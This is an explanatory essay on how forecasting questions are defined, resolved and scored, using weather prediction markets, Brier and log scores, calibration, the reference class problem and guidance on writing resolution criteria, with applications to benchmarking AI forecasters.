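# Resolution criteria and the scoring of AI forecasts and probability claims

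## How a forecast is defined, resolved and scored

Resolution criteria are the written rules that specify which facts, from which source and by what date, make the answer to a forecasting question Yes or No. A human or AI forecaster estimates the probability that the answer will be Yes. Later, somebody applies the criteria and records the answer, and a formula scores the forecast by how far the probability was from that answer. Researchers use these scores to rank AI forecasters. Most problems arise before the scoring, which is easy arithmetic, because the short question, the criteria written under it and the recorded answer can all disagree.

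### One weather forecast, two probabilities

The day's highest temperature in New York is a useful first example because few people dispute what a temperature is. Two prediction markets, Kalshi and Polymarket, let people trade on it. A contract pays $1 if the answer is Yes and nothing if it is No, so a trader who gives Yes a 60% chance should buy below 60 cents and sell above. Observers therefore read the price as the traders' collective estimate of the probability. In *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature*, Crosier (2026) reads Kalshi's prices this way and specifies that they refer to the high at the settlement station, the one weather station named in the contract.

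For New York, that station was Central Park throughout Crosier's data, which end on 12 August 2026. Polymarket uses LaGuardia Airport for what looks like the same market (Gebele and Matthes, 2026, *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price*), and the two places often record different temperatures. Grass, concrete, shade, nearby water and distance from the city centre all affect a station's reading, according to the brokerage Interactive Brokers.

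Suppose the headline question, the short version shown to ordinary readers, is whether New York's high on 6 August 2026 will be above 85°F. Kalshi's *NHIGH* contract terms use the maximum that the National Weather Service publishes for Central Park in its Daily Climate Report. A reading of exactly 85°F resolves to No, and corrections made after the contract expires have no effect. Kalshi's *Weather Markets* explains that the Weather Service keeps standard time all year for these reports, so in summer "6 August" runs from 1:00 AM to 12:59 AM the following morning. Polymarket's rule for that day, copied in Orrery's *Highest temperature in NYC on August 6?*, uses the LaGuardia figures in the "Daily Observations" table on the website Weather Underground, even if the summary box on the same site shows a different high.

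Suppose the forecaster expects 85°F in Central Park and 86°F at LaGuardia. Crosier found that the market's forecasts, after the first hour of trading on the previous day, had a root-mean-square error of about 2.4°F, averaged over seven cities. If errors of that size follow a bell curve, the chance of a whole-degree reading of 86 or more is about 42% for Central Park and 58% for LaGuardia. The forecaster should therefore give two different probabilities based on the same view of the weather, though they would seem contradictory to a reader who saw only the headline.

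A temperature question needs to name the data source as well as the station. In an example from Interactive Brokers, one day's peak was 88°F in the Weather Service's time-series viewer, 87°F in the daily climate report and 86°F in the hourly airport-style reports, because the sources sample and process the readings differently. A contract on "above 86°F" would pay out under either of the first two sources but not under the hourly reports.

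Criteria also change while the headline stays the same. The trading app Robinhood offered a contract on the temperature in Central Park in *NYC Daily Temperature High December 17 2025*, and one on the temperature at LaGuardia four months later in *New York City Daily Temperature High April 27 2026*. Gizmodo's *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co* (2026) reports that on 14 August 2026 Kalshi switched its New York market from the National Weather Service to data from The Weather Company, a private forecaster. Kalshi's undated help page still names the National Weather Service as the source for daily markets.

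### Three events behind one probability

A stated probability may refer to any of three events. H is the event that the answer to the headline question, as an ordinary reader understands it, is Yes. C is the event that the facts meet the written criteria. R is the event that the resolver records Yes. The resolver applies the criteria and may be a person, a committee, a vote of token holders or an AI system.

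How far apart can the probabilities of H and C be? Each can happen together with the other or alone:

P(C) = P(C and H) + P(C without H)

P(H) = P(C and H) + P(H without C)

Subtracting the second line from the first removes the shared part:

P(C) − P(H) = P(C without H) − P(H without C)

Neither term on the right can be negative, and they sum to the chance that exactly one of H and C is true. The probabilities of H and C can therefore differ by at most that chance.

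Suppose an ordinary reader takes the New York question to mean that the temperature rose above 85°F somewhere in the city. If the afternoon is hot in Queens but cooler in Central Park, H can happen without C. Suppose the chance of that is 12%, and the chance of the reverse, which would require something unusual such as a faulty sensor, is 1%. P(C) is then 11 points below P(H), which is within the 13-point limit. A forecaster that gives Central Park 42% should therefore give the headline 53%.

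People with money at stake may try to cause the reverse case, in which the criteria are met although the event did not happen. Claims Journal's *Kalshi Weather Odds Are Coming to a Weather App Near You* (2026) reports that officials suspected tampering at a weather station at Paris's Charles de Gaulle airport in 2026, and that the investigation by police and prosecutors was still open in late August. Someone who warms a sensor can push the published figure over a threshold that the surrounding air never reached. If the criteria refer only to the published figure, they have been met, and the resolver is right to enter Yes. The resolver is also right to use an incorrect reading if the Weather Service corrects it too late to count. Both cases are gaps between H and C, although a losing trader will probably call them errors in the outcome.

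Two different events can have equal probabilities, because the two kinds of mismatch can cancel. The algebra behind the bound also requires H to be either true or false. Different readers may take "New York's highest temperature" to mean different events, and until someone picks a reading, there is no single P(H) to compare the other probabilities with.

The inequality can also be used in reverse, to infer from two forecasts the minimum probability that their outcomes differ. The forecaster above gave Central Park 42% and LaGuardia 58%, which implies at least a 16% chance that the two stations land on opposite sides of the threshold, however closely their temperatures usually move together.

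Exactly the same steps work for C and R:

P(R) − P(C) = P(R without C) − P(C without R)

An outcome error is a recorded answer that differs from the one a correct reading of the criteria and the facts would give. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026), AI agents recorded answers to 1,499 questions, and an expert forecaster checked a random 100 of them by hand. The expert found one Yes that should have been No and one No that should have been Yes. These two errors offset each other, so correcting them would leave the share of Yes answers unchanged.

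The expert also found two questions with recorded answers that the resolver should have annulled, meaning withdrawn without a Yes or a No. Forecasts on annulled questions receive no score, so the probability relevant to scoring is the chance of a recorded Yes given that the question is not annulled.

Put the two steps together and P(R) can differ from P(H) by at most the chance that H and C come apart plus the chance that C and R do. For a thermometer both are usually small, but the second is never zero. Kalshi's filed terms allow the company to review an outcome before settlement, and to name a new source after trading has begun if something casts doubt on the old one. A trader in the Central Park contract is betting a little on those decisions too. (Disputes over them have a section of their own.)

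### What the scores reward

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the recorded outcome, counting Yes as 1 and No as 0, averaged over questions. Lower scores are better. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the resolver records Yes and 0.81 if No. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 whatever the outcomes.

The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the recorded answer. It is zero for a perfect forecast and negative otherwise, so higher is better. It differs most from the Brier score when a confident forecast is wrong. If a forecaster says 99% and the answer is No, the Brier score for that question is 0.98, close to the worst possible score of 1. The log score, using natural logarithms, is about −4.6. A forecast of 100% would have scored minus infinity, and the forecaster's average would have stayed there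 however good the later forecasts were.

Both are proper scoring rules: a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true probability. For the Brier score a line of algebra is enough. Let p be the forecaster's real probability of Yes and q the number it reports. Its expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term does not depend on the report, and the squared term is zero only when q equals p. For the log score, the expected value is p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q), which is also highest at q = p. Some plausible-looking alternatives do not reward honest reporting. If the penalty were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, someone who believed 70% would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70% but only 0.30 for reporting 100%, and would learn to exaggerate.

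The outcome in these formulas is R, so a proper score gives a forecaster reason to report the probability that the resolver will record Yes. That is the probability of the headline event only so far as H, C and R coincide. Because the Brier score squares the error, a forecaster who answers the Central Park question with its LaGuardia probability, 58% instead of 42%, adds just under 0.03 to its expected score on that question. In the test by Bosse and colleagues, the best model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, scored 0.134 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.149. That gap of 0.015 is smaller than the increase from using the wrong station's probability, although few questions in a real set would contain so large a trap.

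### Ten forecasts and one changed answer

The table illustrates the averages with a small invented example. A forecaster gives the probability that the high temperature will exceed a stated threshold on each of ten days, which are listed in order of probability. The last three columns use an incorrect resolution for day 10. The daily report put the high at 87°F, above the threshold of 86°F, but the resolver used the hourly figure of 86°F, which does not exceed it.

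| Day | Forecast | Recorded | Brier | Log | Recorded, day 10 changed | Brier | Log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | No | 0.01 | −0.105 | No | 0.01 | −0.105 |
| 2 | 10% | No | 0.01 | −0.105 | No | 0.01 | −0.105 |
| 3 | 10% | No | 0.01 | −0.105 | No | 0.01 | −0.105 |
| 4 | 10% | No | 0.01 | −0.105 | No | 0.01 | −0.105 |
| 5 | 50% | Yes | 0.25 | −0.693 | Yes | 0.25 | −0.693 |
| 6 | 50% | No | 0.25 | −0.693 | No | 0.25 | −0.693 |
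| 7 | 90% | Yes | 0.01 | −0.105 | Yes | 0.01 | −0.105 |
| 8 | 90% | Yes | 0.01 | −0.105 | Yes | 0.01 | −0.105 |
| 9 | 90% | Yes | 0.01 | −0.105 | Yes | 0.01 | −0.105 |
| 10 | 90% | Yes | 0.01 | −0.105 | **No** | **0.81** | **−2.303** |
| Average | | | 0.058 | −0.223 | | 0.138 | −0.443 |

One wrongly resolved question out of ten has more than doubled the Brier score and roughly doubled the log penalty, even though the forecasts did not change. In a set of a thousand questions, the same error would change the average Brier score by only 0.0008. A later section covers how such errors accumulate.

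The average alone does not tell what kind of forecaster produced it. For that, statisticians split the Brier score into parts. They sort the forecasts into groups with similar probabilities and compare each group's average forecast with the share of Yes answers in it. Bosse and colleagues use ten groups and write the result as

Brier = calibration − refinement + uncertainty

Calibration usually means that stated probabilities match frequencies, so about 70% of the events to which a forecaster gives 70% should turn out Yes. The calibration term measures departure from that match. It is the squared gap between each group's average forecast and its share of Yes answers, averaged over all forecasts, so zero is perfect. Refinement measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from those that do not. It is the squared gap between each group's share of Yes answers and the base rate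 (the share of Yes answers in the whole set), averaged in the same way, and higher is better. Many authors call this term "resolution", but here that word means deciding outcomes. Uncertainty is the base rate times one minus the base rate. It depends only on how the questions turn out, so it is the same for every forecaster who answers them all.

For the ten days the split comes out as follows.

| | Calibration | Refinement | Uncertainty | Brier |
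|---|---|---|---|---|
| As first recorded | 0.008 | 0.200 | 0.250 | 0.058 |
| Day 10 changed | 0.013 | 0.115 | 0.240 | 0.138 |

The wrong answer raises the calibration term by only 0.005 but lowers refinement by 0.085, so the forecaster now looks much worse at telling hot days from cool ones. Calibration changes little because the sample is small. With four forecasts at 90%, the share of Yes can be 100% or 75% but never 90%, so the change only moves the share from one side of 90% to the other.

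The split is exact when all forecasts in a group are equal, as they are here, and close to exact otherwise. For Gemini 3 Pro, Bosse and colleagues report 0.013 for calibration and 0.085 for refinement. Resolvers recorded Yes for 29.2% of the questions, which makes the uncertainty 0.207. The total, 0.013 − 0.085 + 0.207 = 0.135, matches the reported score of 0.134 to within rounding error. A forecaster who answered 29.2% every time would have scored 0.207, with perfect calibration but no ability to tell one question from another. Among the real models, GPT-5 Mini had slightly better calibration than GPT-5 (0.015 against 0.018) but scored worse overall because its refinement was lower. Calibration figures also depend on which forecasts are grouped together, which is the reference class problem.

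### How researchers test AI forecasters

The most trustworthy way to test a model's forecasts is to ask it questions before anybody knows the answers and score it once they are known. Bosse and colleagues did this with questions that their AI agents drafted from news articles and company forecasts, gathering the evidence in October 2025 and recording the answers the following January. Because this is slow, many researchers instead run backtests, in which they ask questions that already have answers and withhold later information from the model. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) lists ways the answers can still leak. A model's training data may extend past its stated cutoff date. Search engines apply date limits unreliably; a search for "jan 6" restricted to pages from before 2020 returned results about American politics, although the date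 became associated with politics only after the Capitol riot of 2021. The choice of questions can also give away answers. Whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100 was a fair question in 2021, but a forecaster who knows that the grading takes place in 2025 can rule out Yes, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026.

Researchers also take ready-made questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, which come with resolution criteria, recorded outcomes and a human forecast to use as a benchmark. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model that finds the human forecast online can match it by copying it. A copied price also depends on the criteria of the market it came from, so a model that answers Kalshi's Central Park question with Polymarket's price has given the probability for LaGuardia.

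## What a stated probability refers to

Ordinary readers of weather forecasts also attach a sound number to the wrong event, and psychologists have measured how often.

### The number and the event in a rain forecast

American weather forecasts have included a "chance of rain" since 1965. The National Weather Service defines it as the likelihood that a measurable amount falls at any given point in the forecast area during a stated period. By the late 1970s some meteorologists wanted to drop the percentages because surveys suggested that the public did not understand them. Murphy, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1980) objected in *Misinterpretations of Precipitation Probability Forecasts* that the surveys had mixed up two possible mistakes, misreading the number and misreading the event.

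In May 1979 they put both possibilities to 79 people in Eugene, Oregon, most of them students who had answered an advertisement in the campus newspaper. One question offered four readings of a 30% forecast:

- rain for 30% of the period;
- a 30% chance of rain at any particular point, such as the respondent's house;
- a 30% chance of rain somewhere in the area;
- rain over 30% of the area, if it rains at all.

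Only 39% correctly chose the particular point, while 56% chose "somewhere in the area". Respondents understood the number much better. For an 80% forecast, 90% picked the right meaning. For a 20% forecast, 65% did, and most of the rest chose an answer that was wrong only because it said rain would fall on "exactly" 2 occasions in 10. The percentages did not cause the confusion about the event, since just 28% chose the particular point when the forecast was "precipitation is likely today".

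The sample was small and far from typical. In pre-tests with 236 people in other towns, 51% correctly chose the particular point and 43% mistakenly chose the area, so the mistake may have been the majority answer only in Eugene.

The two readings can give very different probabilities. Suppose a forecast area contains five towns, each with a 30% chance of rain. The chance of rain in at least one town is also 30% if it always rains in all of them or none, but about 83% (1 − 0.7⁵) if rain in each town is independent of the others.

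For *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* (2005), Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues surveyed 750 people in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York in autumn 2002. They asked whether the forecast in the title meant rain in 30% of the region, for 30% of the time, or on 30% of days like tomorrow. About two thirds of the New Yorkers chose days, which the researchers counted as correct. Only a fifth to a third did in the European cities, where the most common answer was time. Some people gave other readings, such as that three meteorologists in ten expect rain or that 30 of every 100 clouds are black. The misreadings seem to have had little effect on behaviour. On average, people who chose days would take an umbrella at a 56% chance of rain, and those who chose region would take one at 51%.

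The results are hard to compare with those from Eugene because the street survey did not offer a choice between rain at one point and rain somewhere. Gigerenzer and colleagues also disagreed about the diagnosis. They thought the public lacks the reference class, the set of cases that the 30% is a share of, and proposed adding a sentence to the forecast to explain that it rains after 3 in 10 such predictions. Murphy and Winkler had written in 1971 that a rain probability concerns a "unique situation" and not a large collection of similar ones. Gigerenzer and colleagues answered that people still judge a forecaster's accuracy on a collection of days.

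More recent surveys differ widely, partly because they count different answers as correct. Fleischhut, Herzog and Hertwig (2020), in *Weather Literacy in Times of Climate Change*, surveyed a representative sample of 1,004 people in Germany. Only 23% took a 30% forecast to mean rain on 30% of such days, while 47% thought it meant rain in 30% of the area. Of 144 experts at the German weather service, 21% also chose the area reading. In a YouGov poll of Americans, 63% chose the answer counted as correct for "Precipitation: 80%", but that answer was an 80% probability of rain "in your area", which could mean at one point or anywhere in the area. A survey of weather-app users, *That's not what my app says*, found that most read the probability correctly. Yet a clear majority did not consider a rain forecast inaccurate if they stayed dry but it rained nearby, which means they were judging it by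 the wrong event.

Experts have not agreed on which class of days a rain probability refers to. Gigerenzer and colleagues used days like tomorrow, while Fleischhut and colleagues used days with the same forecast. In the University of Washington's *People's misperceptions cloud their understanding of rainy weather forecasts* (2009), the psychologist Susan Joslyn explains a 20% forecast as rain on 20% of days "with exactly the same atmospheric conditions", a class that, taken literally, contains only one day.

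### One case, many classes

The logician John Venn described the difficulty in *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866 and later revised. Suppose that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten Englishmen but benefits nine out of ten consumptives (people with tuberculosis), and that John Smith, a consumptive Englishman, is deciding whether to go. Both frequencies may be accurate, but the first gives him a 10% chance of benefiting and the second 90%.

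Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher who defined probability as the frequency of an attribute in a long series, named this the problem of the reference class. In *The Theory of Probability* (1949) he recommended using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. For Smith that would be consumptive Englishmen, if such statistics exist. If they don't, Reichenbach thought the only option was to gather more information about the overlap. But if the class is narrowed further by Smith's age, job, house and doctor, he soon becomes its only member. The frequency is then either 0 or 1, and nobody knows which until after his stay in Madeira.

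A forecaster may have figures for a broad class but not for a narrower one inside it. Thorn (2017), in *On the preference for more specific reference classes*, argues that the forecaster often doesn't have to choose between good statistics and relevant ones, because they can estimate the narrower class's frequency from the broader one's and use that estimate. This is sensible advice where one class contains the other, but Smith's two classes only overlap, and each suggests a different estimate for the people in both.

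### Hájek's argument that everyone has the problem

Philosophers long treated the reference class problem as an objection only to frequency theories. In *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), Alan Hájek argues that the other main accounts of probability have their own versions of it.

On the classical account, a probability is the share of equally possible cases in which the event happens, so someone has to choose the cases. In an example from Bas van Fraassen, a factory makes cubes with edges of up to one foot. The chance that a cube's edge is at most half a foot is 1/2 if all edge lengths are equally possible, but 1/8 if all volumes are, because a cube with a half-foot edge has a volume of an eighth of a cubic foot.

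On the logical account, a probability measures how strongly some evidence supports a hypothesis, so it changes with the evidence. A hypothesis about Smith may have one probability given that he is English and another given that he has tuberculosis. Rudolf Carnap, the best-known defender of this account, held that one should use all the evidence one has. One still needs a formula for turning that evidence into a number, and Carnap described a family of such formulas.

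Propensity theorists take a probability to be the tendency of a physical set-up to produce a result. For example, a toss of a fair coin has a tendency of one half to give heads. But if the description of the set-up includes the exact force, spin and height of the toss, the tendency may be close to 0 or 1, so propensity theorists have to say which description is right.

The remaining view, subjectivism, treats a probability as a person's degree of belief. Some subjectivists require people to match their beliefs to known frequencies, so they must still say which frequencies. Others require only that a person's beliefs be consistent with one another, and they do avoid the reference class problem. Hájek objects that they avoid it by offering no theory at all, since they leave it unclear why such a probability should guide anyone's decisions. Under their account, one doctor could be 90% sure that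 Madeira will help Smith and another 10% sure on the same evidence, and both would be acceptable as long as each doctor's own beliefs were consistent.

Hájek's own proposal concerns the order of definition. Textbooks usually start with the probability of A by itself, and define a conditional probability from it:

P(A given B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

Hájek treats conditional probability as basic, so "the probability that Smith benefits" is incomplete until a condition is given. The probability is 10% given that Smith is English and 90% given that he is consumptive, and these two statements do not conflict. This removes what Hájek calls the metaphysical problem of saying what Smith's one true probability is. Hájek concedes that an epistemological problem remains, because Smith's doctor still has to decide which conditional probability to act on.

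That concession leaves a forecaster without most of what they wanted. *The propensity theory* (2007), in the same issue of *Synthese*, is more ambitious and offers a solution for propensities that combines decision theory with Judea Pearl's causal models. A causal model is a better guide for Smith than raw frequency because his question is what the move would do to him. But somebody must choose the variables in the model, and that looks much like choosing a reference class.

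Ideally a forecaster would find a class that nobody could divide into parts with different frequencies. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) points out that this requirement covers every possible division of the data, so nobody can verify it with finite data. The paper offers more hope for forecasts made in bulk. Suppose one model gives each of a thousand patients a 30% chance of recovery and another gives each 60%. Those patients are themselves a class, and the share who recover cannot be both 30% and 60%. Once the outcomes are in, they will show that at least one model was wrong about the group, and its makers can correct it. This narrows disagreements between models but does not determine the right probability for Smith.

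### What resolution criteria leave open

Written criteria, such as Kalshi's terms for the New York question, can specify which event a forecast is about, but they don't determine which past cases should inform it. A forecaster could use earlier readings for 6 August, readings from recent August days, or readings from days when the market expected 85°F.

The 42% that the previous section gave for Central Park depends on a choice of this kind, because it uses Crosier's average error for seven cities. If New York's own errors were half that size, the same calculation would give 34%. The rule and the expected temperature would be the same, and only the class of past errors would differ. The outcome cannot show which class was better, since one hot or cool afternoon is compatible with both numbers.

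Checking a forecaster requires choosing which forecasts to group together, and the competing definitions of a rain forecast group them differently. A meteorologist might use the class "days like tomorrow" to make a forecast. The class "days with this forecast" is for checking it afterwards, and may include a mild day in March and a thundery one in July if both had a 30% forecast. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, Dawid (1982) prefers the second kind of class because anyone can see which days had a 30% forecast. He doubts that anyone can pick out days that are alike in all relevant respects, or that different forecasters would agree on them.

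### Calibration depends on the cases selected

Dawid's main result shows how freely the test cases can be chosen. He imagines a forecaster who states each day the probability of rain for the next day, knowing how all the earlier forecasts turned out. An examiner chooses which days to test, using any rule that relies only on information available before the day being tested, such as every Monday, every day with a forecast near 30%, or every day after a wet one. Dawid calls such rules admissible. He excludes rules that depend on the day's outcome, because an examiner could then select only dry days, and the frequency of rain in the test would be zero.

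Let pₖ be the share of selected days with rain, among the first k days, and let πₖ be the average forecast for those same days. The theorem is that a coherent forecaster, one whose beliefs obey the laws of probability, must be certain that

pₖ − πₖ → 0

as the number of selected days grows without limit. The reason is fairly simple. Take each day's error to be the outcome (1 or 0) minus the forecast. By the forecaster's own beliefs the expected error is zero, whatever happened on earlier days. Errors on the selected days therefore have no tendency to build up in either direction, and their average shrinks to nothing.

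This theorem describes what a coherent forecaster must believe about their own calibration, and that belief may be wrong. Dawid found this troubling because real forecasters are often miscalibrated, yet a coherent one must give zero probability to being miscalibrated forever. Oakes (1985) described, for a given forecasting system, a world in which the chance of rain always differs from the system's forecast. In that world the system fails the calibration test, however certain its user was that it would pass.

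The theorem also sets a demanding standard, since the match should hold for every admissible selection. Dawid's example of a forecaster who passes one test and fails another is somebody who forecasts roughly the share of wet days so far. Suppose that it rains on 30% of days in the long run, but on 60% of days that follow a wet day. For the total to come out at 30%, it must rain on about 17% of days that follow a dry one. After a while the forecaster says 30% every day, with these results:

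| Days selected | Average forecast | Share with rain |
|---|---|---|
| All days | 30% | 30% |
| Days after a wet day | 30% | 60% |
| Days after a dry day | 30% | 17% |

This forecaster is perfectly calibrated on the usual test, which pools all days with the same forecast. A rival who says 60% after a wet day and 17% after a dry one is calibrated in every row and has a better Brier score, 0.171 against 0.210. Dawid warns that adjusting forecasts until the overall calibration curve looks right does not guarantee calibration on other selections of forecasts. An AI model with a good overall curve may likewise be overconfident about elections and underconfident about sport, so the mix of questions in a benchmark matters.

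Most tests of AI models also lack the daily feedback in Dawid's set-up. In *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) review the theorems and conclude that a coherent forecaster who knows all previous outcomes always expects to be calibrated. Without that feedback, a coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated only under further conditions. Suppose a model answers a hundred questions in one batch, and all of them will come out Yes if one party wins an election and No if it loses. If the model gives that party a 50% chance of winning, it should answer 50% to every question. The share of Yes outcomes will be either 100% or 0%, so the calibration curve will look very poor, although the model may have been right about the election.

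### A hundred cardinals

Good forecasts can do worse than uninformed ones on a calibration test even when nobody has made a mistake. Paleka and colleagues, building on Eigil Rischel's essay *Against Calibration*, give the example of a conclave with 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope, and a dataset that asks of each cardinal whether he will be chosen. One forecaster knows nothing about the Church and gives every cardinal 1%. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners and about 0.5% to each of the other 95. One of the front-runners wins.

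The uninformed forecaster is perfectly calibrated, with one Yes in a hundred forecasts of 1%. The informed forecaster is not: one of the five forecasts of 10% came true, which is 20%, and none of the 95 others did. Taking the smaller forecasts as exactly 0.5%, the scores defined in the previous section come out like this:

| | Calibration term | Refinement | Brier | Log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for everybody | 0 | 0 | 0.0099 | −0.056 |
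| Front-runners at 10% | 0.0005 | 0.0019 | 0.0085 | −0.032 |

The informed forecaster is less well calibrated than the uninformed one but has a better Brier score, because the gain in refinement is more than three times the loss in calibration. Ranking the two by calibration alone would put the uninformed forecaster first.

A single conclave cannot show whether the informed forecaster was miscalibrated. The share of the five front-runners who win must be 0% or 20%, so a forecast of 10% for each can never match it. Over many conclaves, the forecast would match if one of the five won about half the time. The uninformed forecaster was certain to look calibrated, because exactly one of the hundred cardinals had to win. If an outsider had won, the informed forecaster's Brier score would have been 0.0104, slightly worse than the uninformed forecaster's.

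The verdict also depends on the grouping, so an examiner could change it by using wider groups, without changing any forecast. With all 100 of the informed forecaster's answers in one group, the average forecast is 0.975% against a share of 1%, an almost perfect match.

### Probability as a betting price

Bruno de Finetti, the Italian founder of modern subjectivism, would have regarded much of this search for the right class as a mistake. For him a probability is a price that a person finds fair. Dawid gives the definition as follows. Let A be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Your probability for the event is π if you regard as fair a bet that returns

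c(A − π)

where c sets the stake. Somebody else may choose c, and may make it negative, so you must be equally willing to take either side. With π at 0.42 and c at $1, you gain 58 cents if Central Park passes 85°F and lose 42 cents if it does not. With c at −$1 the gain and the loss change places.

De Finetti adds one requirement, coherence, which means that no combination of bets you regard as fair can guarantee you a loss. A person who prices a $1 bet on Yes at 60 cents and a $1 bet on No at 50 cents violates it, because an opponent can sell them both bets for $1.10 and pay out only $1 whichever wins. The ordinary laws of probability follow from this requirement. Conditional probabilities come from called-off bets, which are refunded unless a stated condition is met. An annulled forecasting question works the same way.

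A probability read as a betting price does not require a reference class, such as a series of similar days. Murphy and Winkler explained a 30% rain forecast this way, as meaning that the forecaster is indifferent between three dollars for sure and ten dollars if measurable rain falls. Dawid similarly thinks that a subjective forecast is usually better understood as an estimate of the event itself (1 if it happens, 0 if it doesn't) than as an estimate of an underlying "objective" probability.

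De Finetti does get rid of the one true probability, but the wording of the bet still has to define the event. "Ten dollars if it rains tomorrow" has no definite price until the parties agree where the rain must fall, how much of it counts and whose gauge they will use. The people in Eugene who chose "somewhere in the area" would have priced a different bet from the one the Weather Service had in mind, and could have done so coherently. The parties also need somebody to decide who has won, and if that person may make mistakes, a careful bettor will price the decision, which is the event R of the previous section.

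The bettor still has to choose which past cases to use. Both 34% and 42% are coherent prices for Central Park, and de Finetti's rules do not favour either. Bettors who use better statistics will tend to win money, which is a good reason to look for such statistics but does not show where to find them. In a comment printed with Dawid's paper, the statistician Joseph Kadane stresses how little coherence requires. A person who is sure that it will rain on all odd-numbered days and on no even-numbered ones is coherent, though Kadane expects that person to be unpleasantly surprised within a few days.

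Some subjectivists would also abandon the usual calibration test. *The calibration question* (1984) dismisses long-run frequencies as irrelevant to the probability of any particular event, and treats calibration as a property of a person's whole body of opinion. It defines calibration so that every coherent set of opinions is well calibrated. This definition is consistent, but it would not help rank forecasters, because both the Weather Service and Kadane's believer in rain on odd-numbered days would pass.

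## Writing the resolution criteria

The criteria for a bet on rain need to specify a place, an amount, a period and a gauge. A question about a war, a law or a new product requires more decisions, and the writer has to make them before knowing which ones will matter.

### The clairvoyant test

Decision analysts had to write clear questions long before forecasting websites existed. Spetzler and Staël von Holstein's *Probability Encoding in Decision Analysis* (1975) describes how consultants at the Stanford Research Institute turned experts' judgments into probabilities. Under the test in the institute's handbook, Staël von Holstein and Matheson's *A Manual for Encoding Probability Distributions* (1978), a quantity is clear enough to ask about if a clairvoyant could state its value as a single number without asking for clarification.

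"The price of wheat in 1980" fails because the clairvoyant would need to know how much wheat, what kind, on what date, at which exchange, and whether to give the buying or the selling price. The handbook's improved version is the closing price of 10,000 bushels on 30 June 1980 at the Chicago Commodity Exchange. Even that omits the kind of wheat, which the handbook lists among the details the clairvoyant would ask for.

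Ronald Howard, the Stanford engineer who named decision analysis, taught the same idea as the "clarity test". A Yes/No question passes if someone who knew all the facts, including future ones, could answer it without asking what you meant. The forecasting website Metaculus names the test after Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who runs forecasting tournaments. Its *Question writing and submission guidelines* list "Will the US decline as a world power?" and "Will Country X be at war with Country Y?" as questions that fail. The second fails because governments now rarely declare war and prefer terms such as "special military operation".

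A question can pass the test and still be useless if nobody can look up the answer. A clairvoyant would know whether the number of fish in the Pacific will be even at noon on New Year's Day, but no resolver could find out. Question writers therefore also limit how long a question should take to resolve. Metaculus rejects most questions that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes. Bosse and colleagues told their AI agents to write questions that a person could resolve in about 10 minutes, although their expert took 13 minutes on average.

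### From key terms to the default answer

Even a clairvoyant would usually need a term defined before answering a forecasting question. *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up*, a guide from FutureSearch, where Bosse and colleagues work, gives the example "Will Waymo expand to London?" Expanding could mean issuing a press release, getting a testing permit or carrying a paying passenger, and these may happen months apart. A broad definition covers more of what readers have in mind but leaves borderline cases to the resolver. A narrow one is easier to apply but may miss the event if it comes in an unexpected form. In the instructions for their agents, Bosse and colleagues suggest replacing "war" with something countable, such as more than ten missiles fired within 24 hours. A naval blockade without such missile fire would then resolve to No. If the term is left undefined, forecasters who agree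 about the facts will give different probabilities, and their scores will depend partly on how well they guessed the definition.

Thresholds need an exact boundary ("at least 50%" or "more than 50%") and a unit. The choice of threshold also determines how much a question can reveal about forecasters' skill. *Best practices for question writing*, a guide to AI forecasting questions, gives the bad example of asking whether global investment in AI research would be below $100 trillion in 2020, to which everybody would have said Yes. Bosse and colleagues told their agents to choose the number that made the outcome most uncertain, even if it was not a round one. This suits a benchmark because skilled forecasters can outscore others by more when outcomes are evenly split. The uncertainty term in the Brier score is 0.25 if half the questions resolve to Yes, but 0.03 if only 3% do. A decision-maker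 may still prefer a question with a lopsided probability. For example, a hospital needs to know the chance that patients will outnumber beds, even if that chance is 3%.

The choice of place is easy to overlook outside weather markets. One question that Bosse and colleagues generated was whether a NATO member would shoot down a crewed Russian military aircraft inside "that same member's national airspace". NATO members take turns patrolling the skies of the Baltic states, so if a German jet shot one down over Estonia, the answer would be No. Another question in the set, about drones, counted incidents over any NATO territory. The narrow version excludes incidents far from the shooter's own borders, but it also excludes one of the likelier ways for the event to happen.

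A time window needs a start, an end and a time zone. Without a start, forecasters may argue over whether something that happened last month counts. Metaculus asks for absolute dates in its *Question Approval Checklist*, because "in the next 100 years" will be hard to interpret once nobody remembers when the question opened. Criteria should also allow for delays between an event and its publication. Another question from Bosse and colleagues was whether measles cases reported by the US Centers for Disease Control would reach 2,000 by 31 December 2025, but a patient who falls ill on 29 December may not enter the count until January. A writer who cares about the disease should wait for the late reports, unless they need an answer at New Year, in which case they should say that late reports do not count.

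When the criteria name a source, they may be about what the source does or about the fact it reports. Metaculus contrasts asking when the World Health Organization will announce the end of the COVID-19 pandemic with asking whether 2021 will be the hottest year on record according to NASA. The first question is about the announcement itself, while the second is about the weather and uses NASA only as a source of information. Metaculus assumes the second kind of reading unless the question's author stresses otherwise. A single named source makes resolution quick, but it may be wrong or may not report the outcome. "Credible reporting" is a more robust criterion for famous events, such as the death of the Dalai Lama, but much less so for minor ones. Bosse and colleagues warned their agents against relying on a one-off report that a consultancy might never publish.

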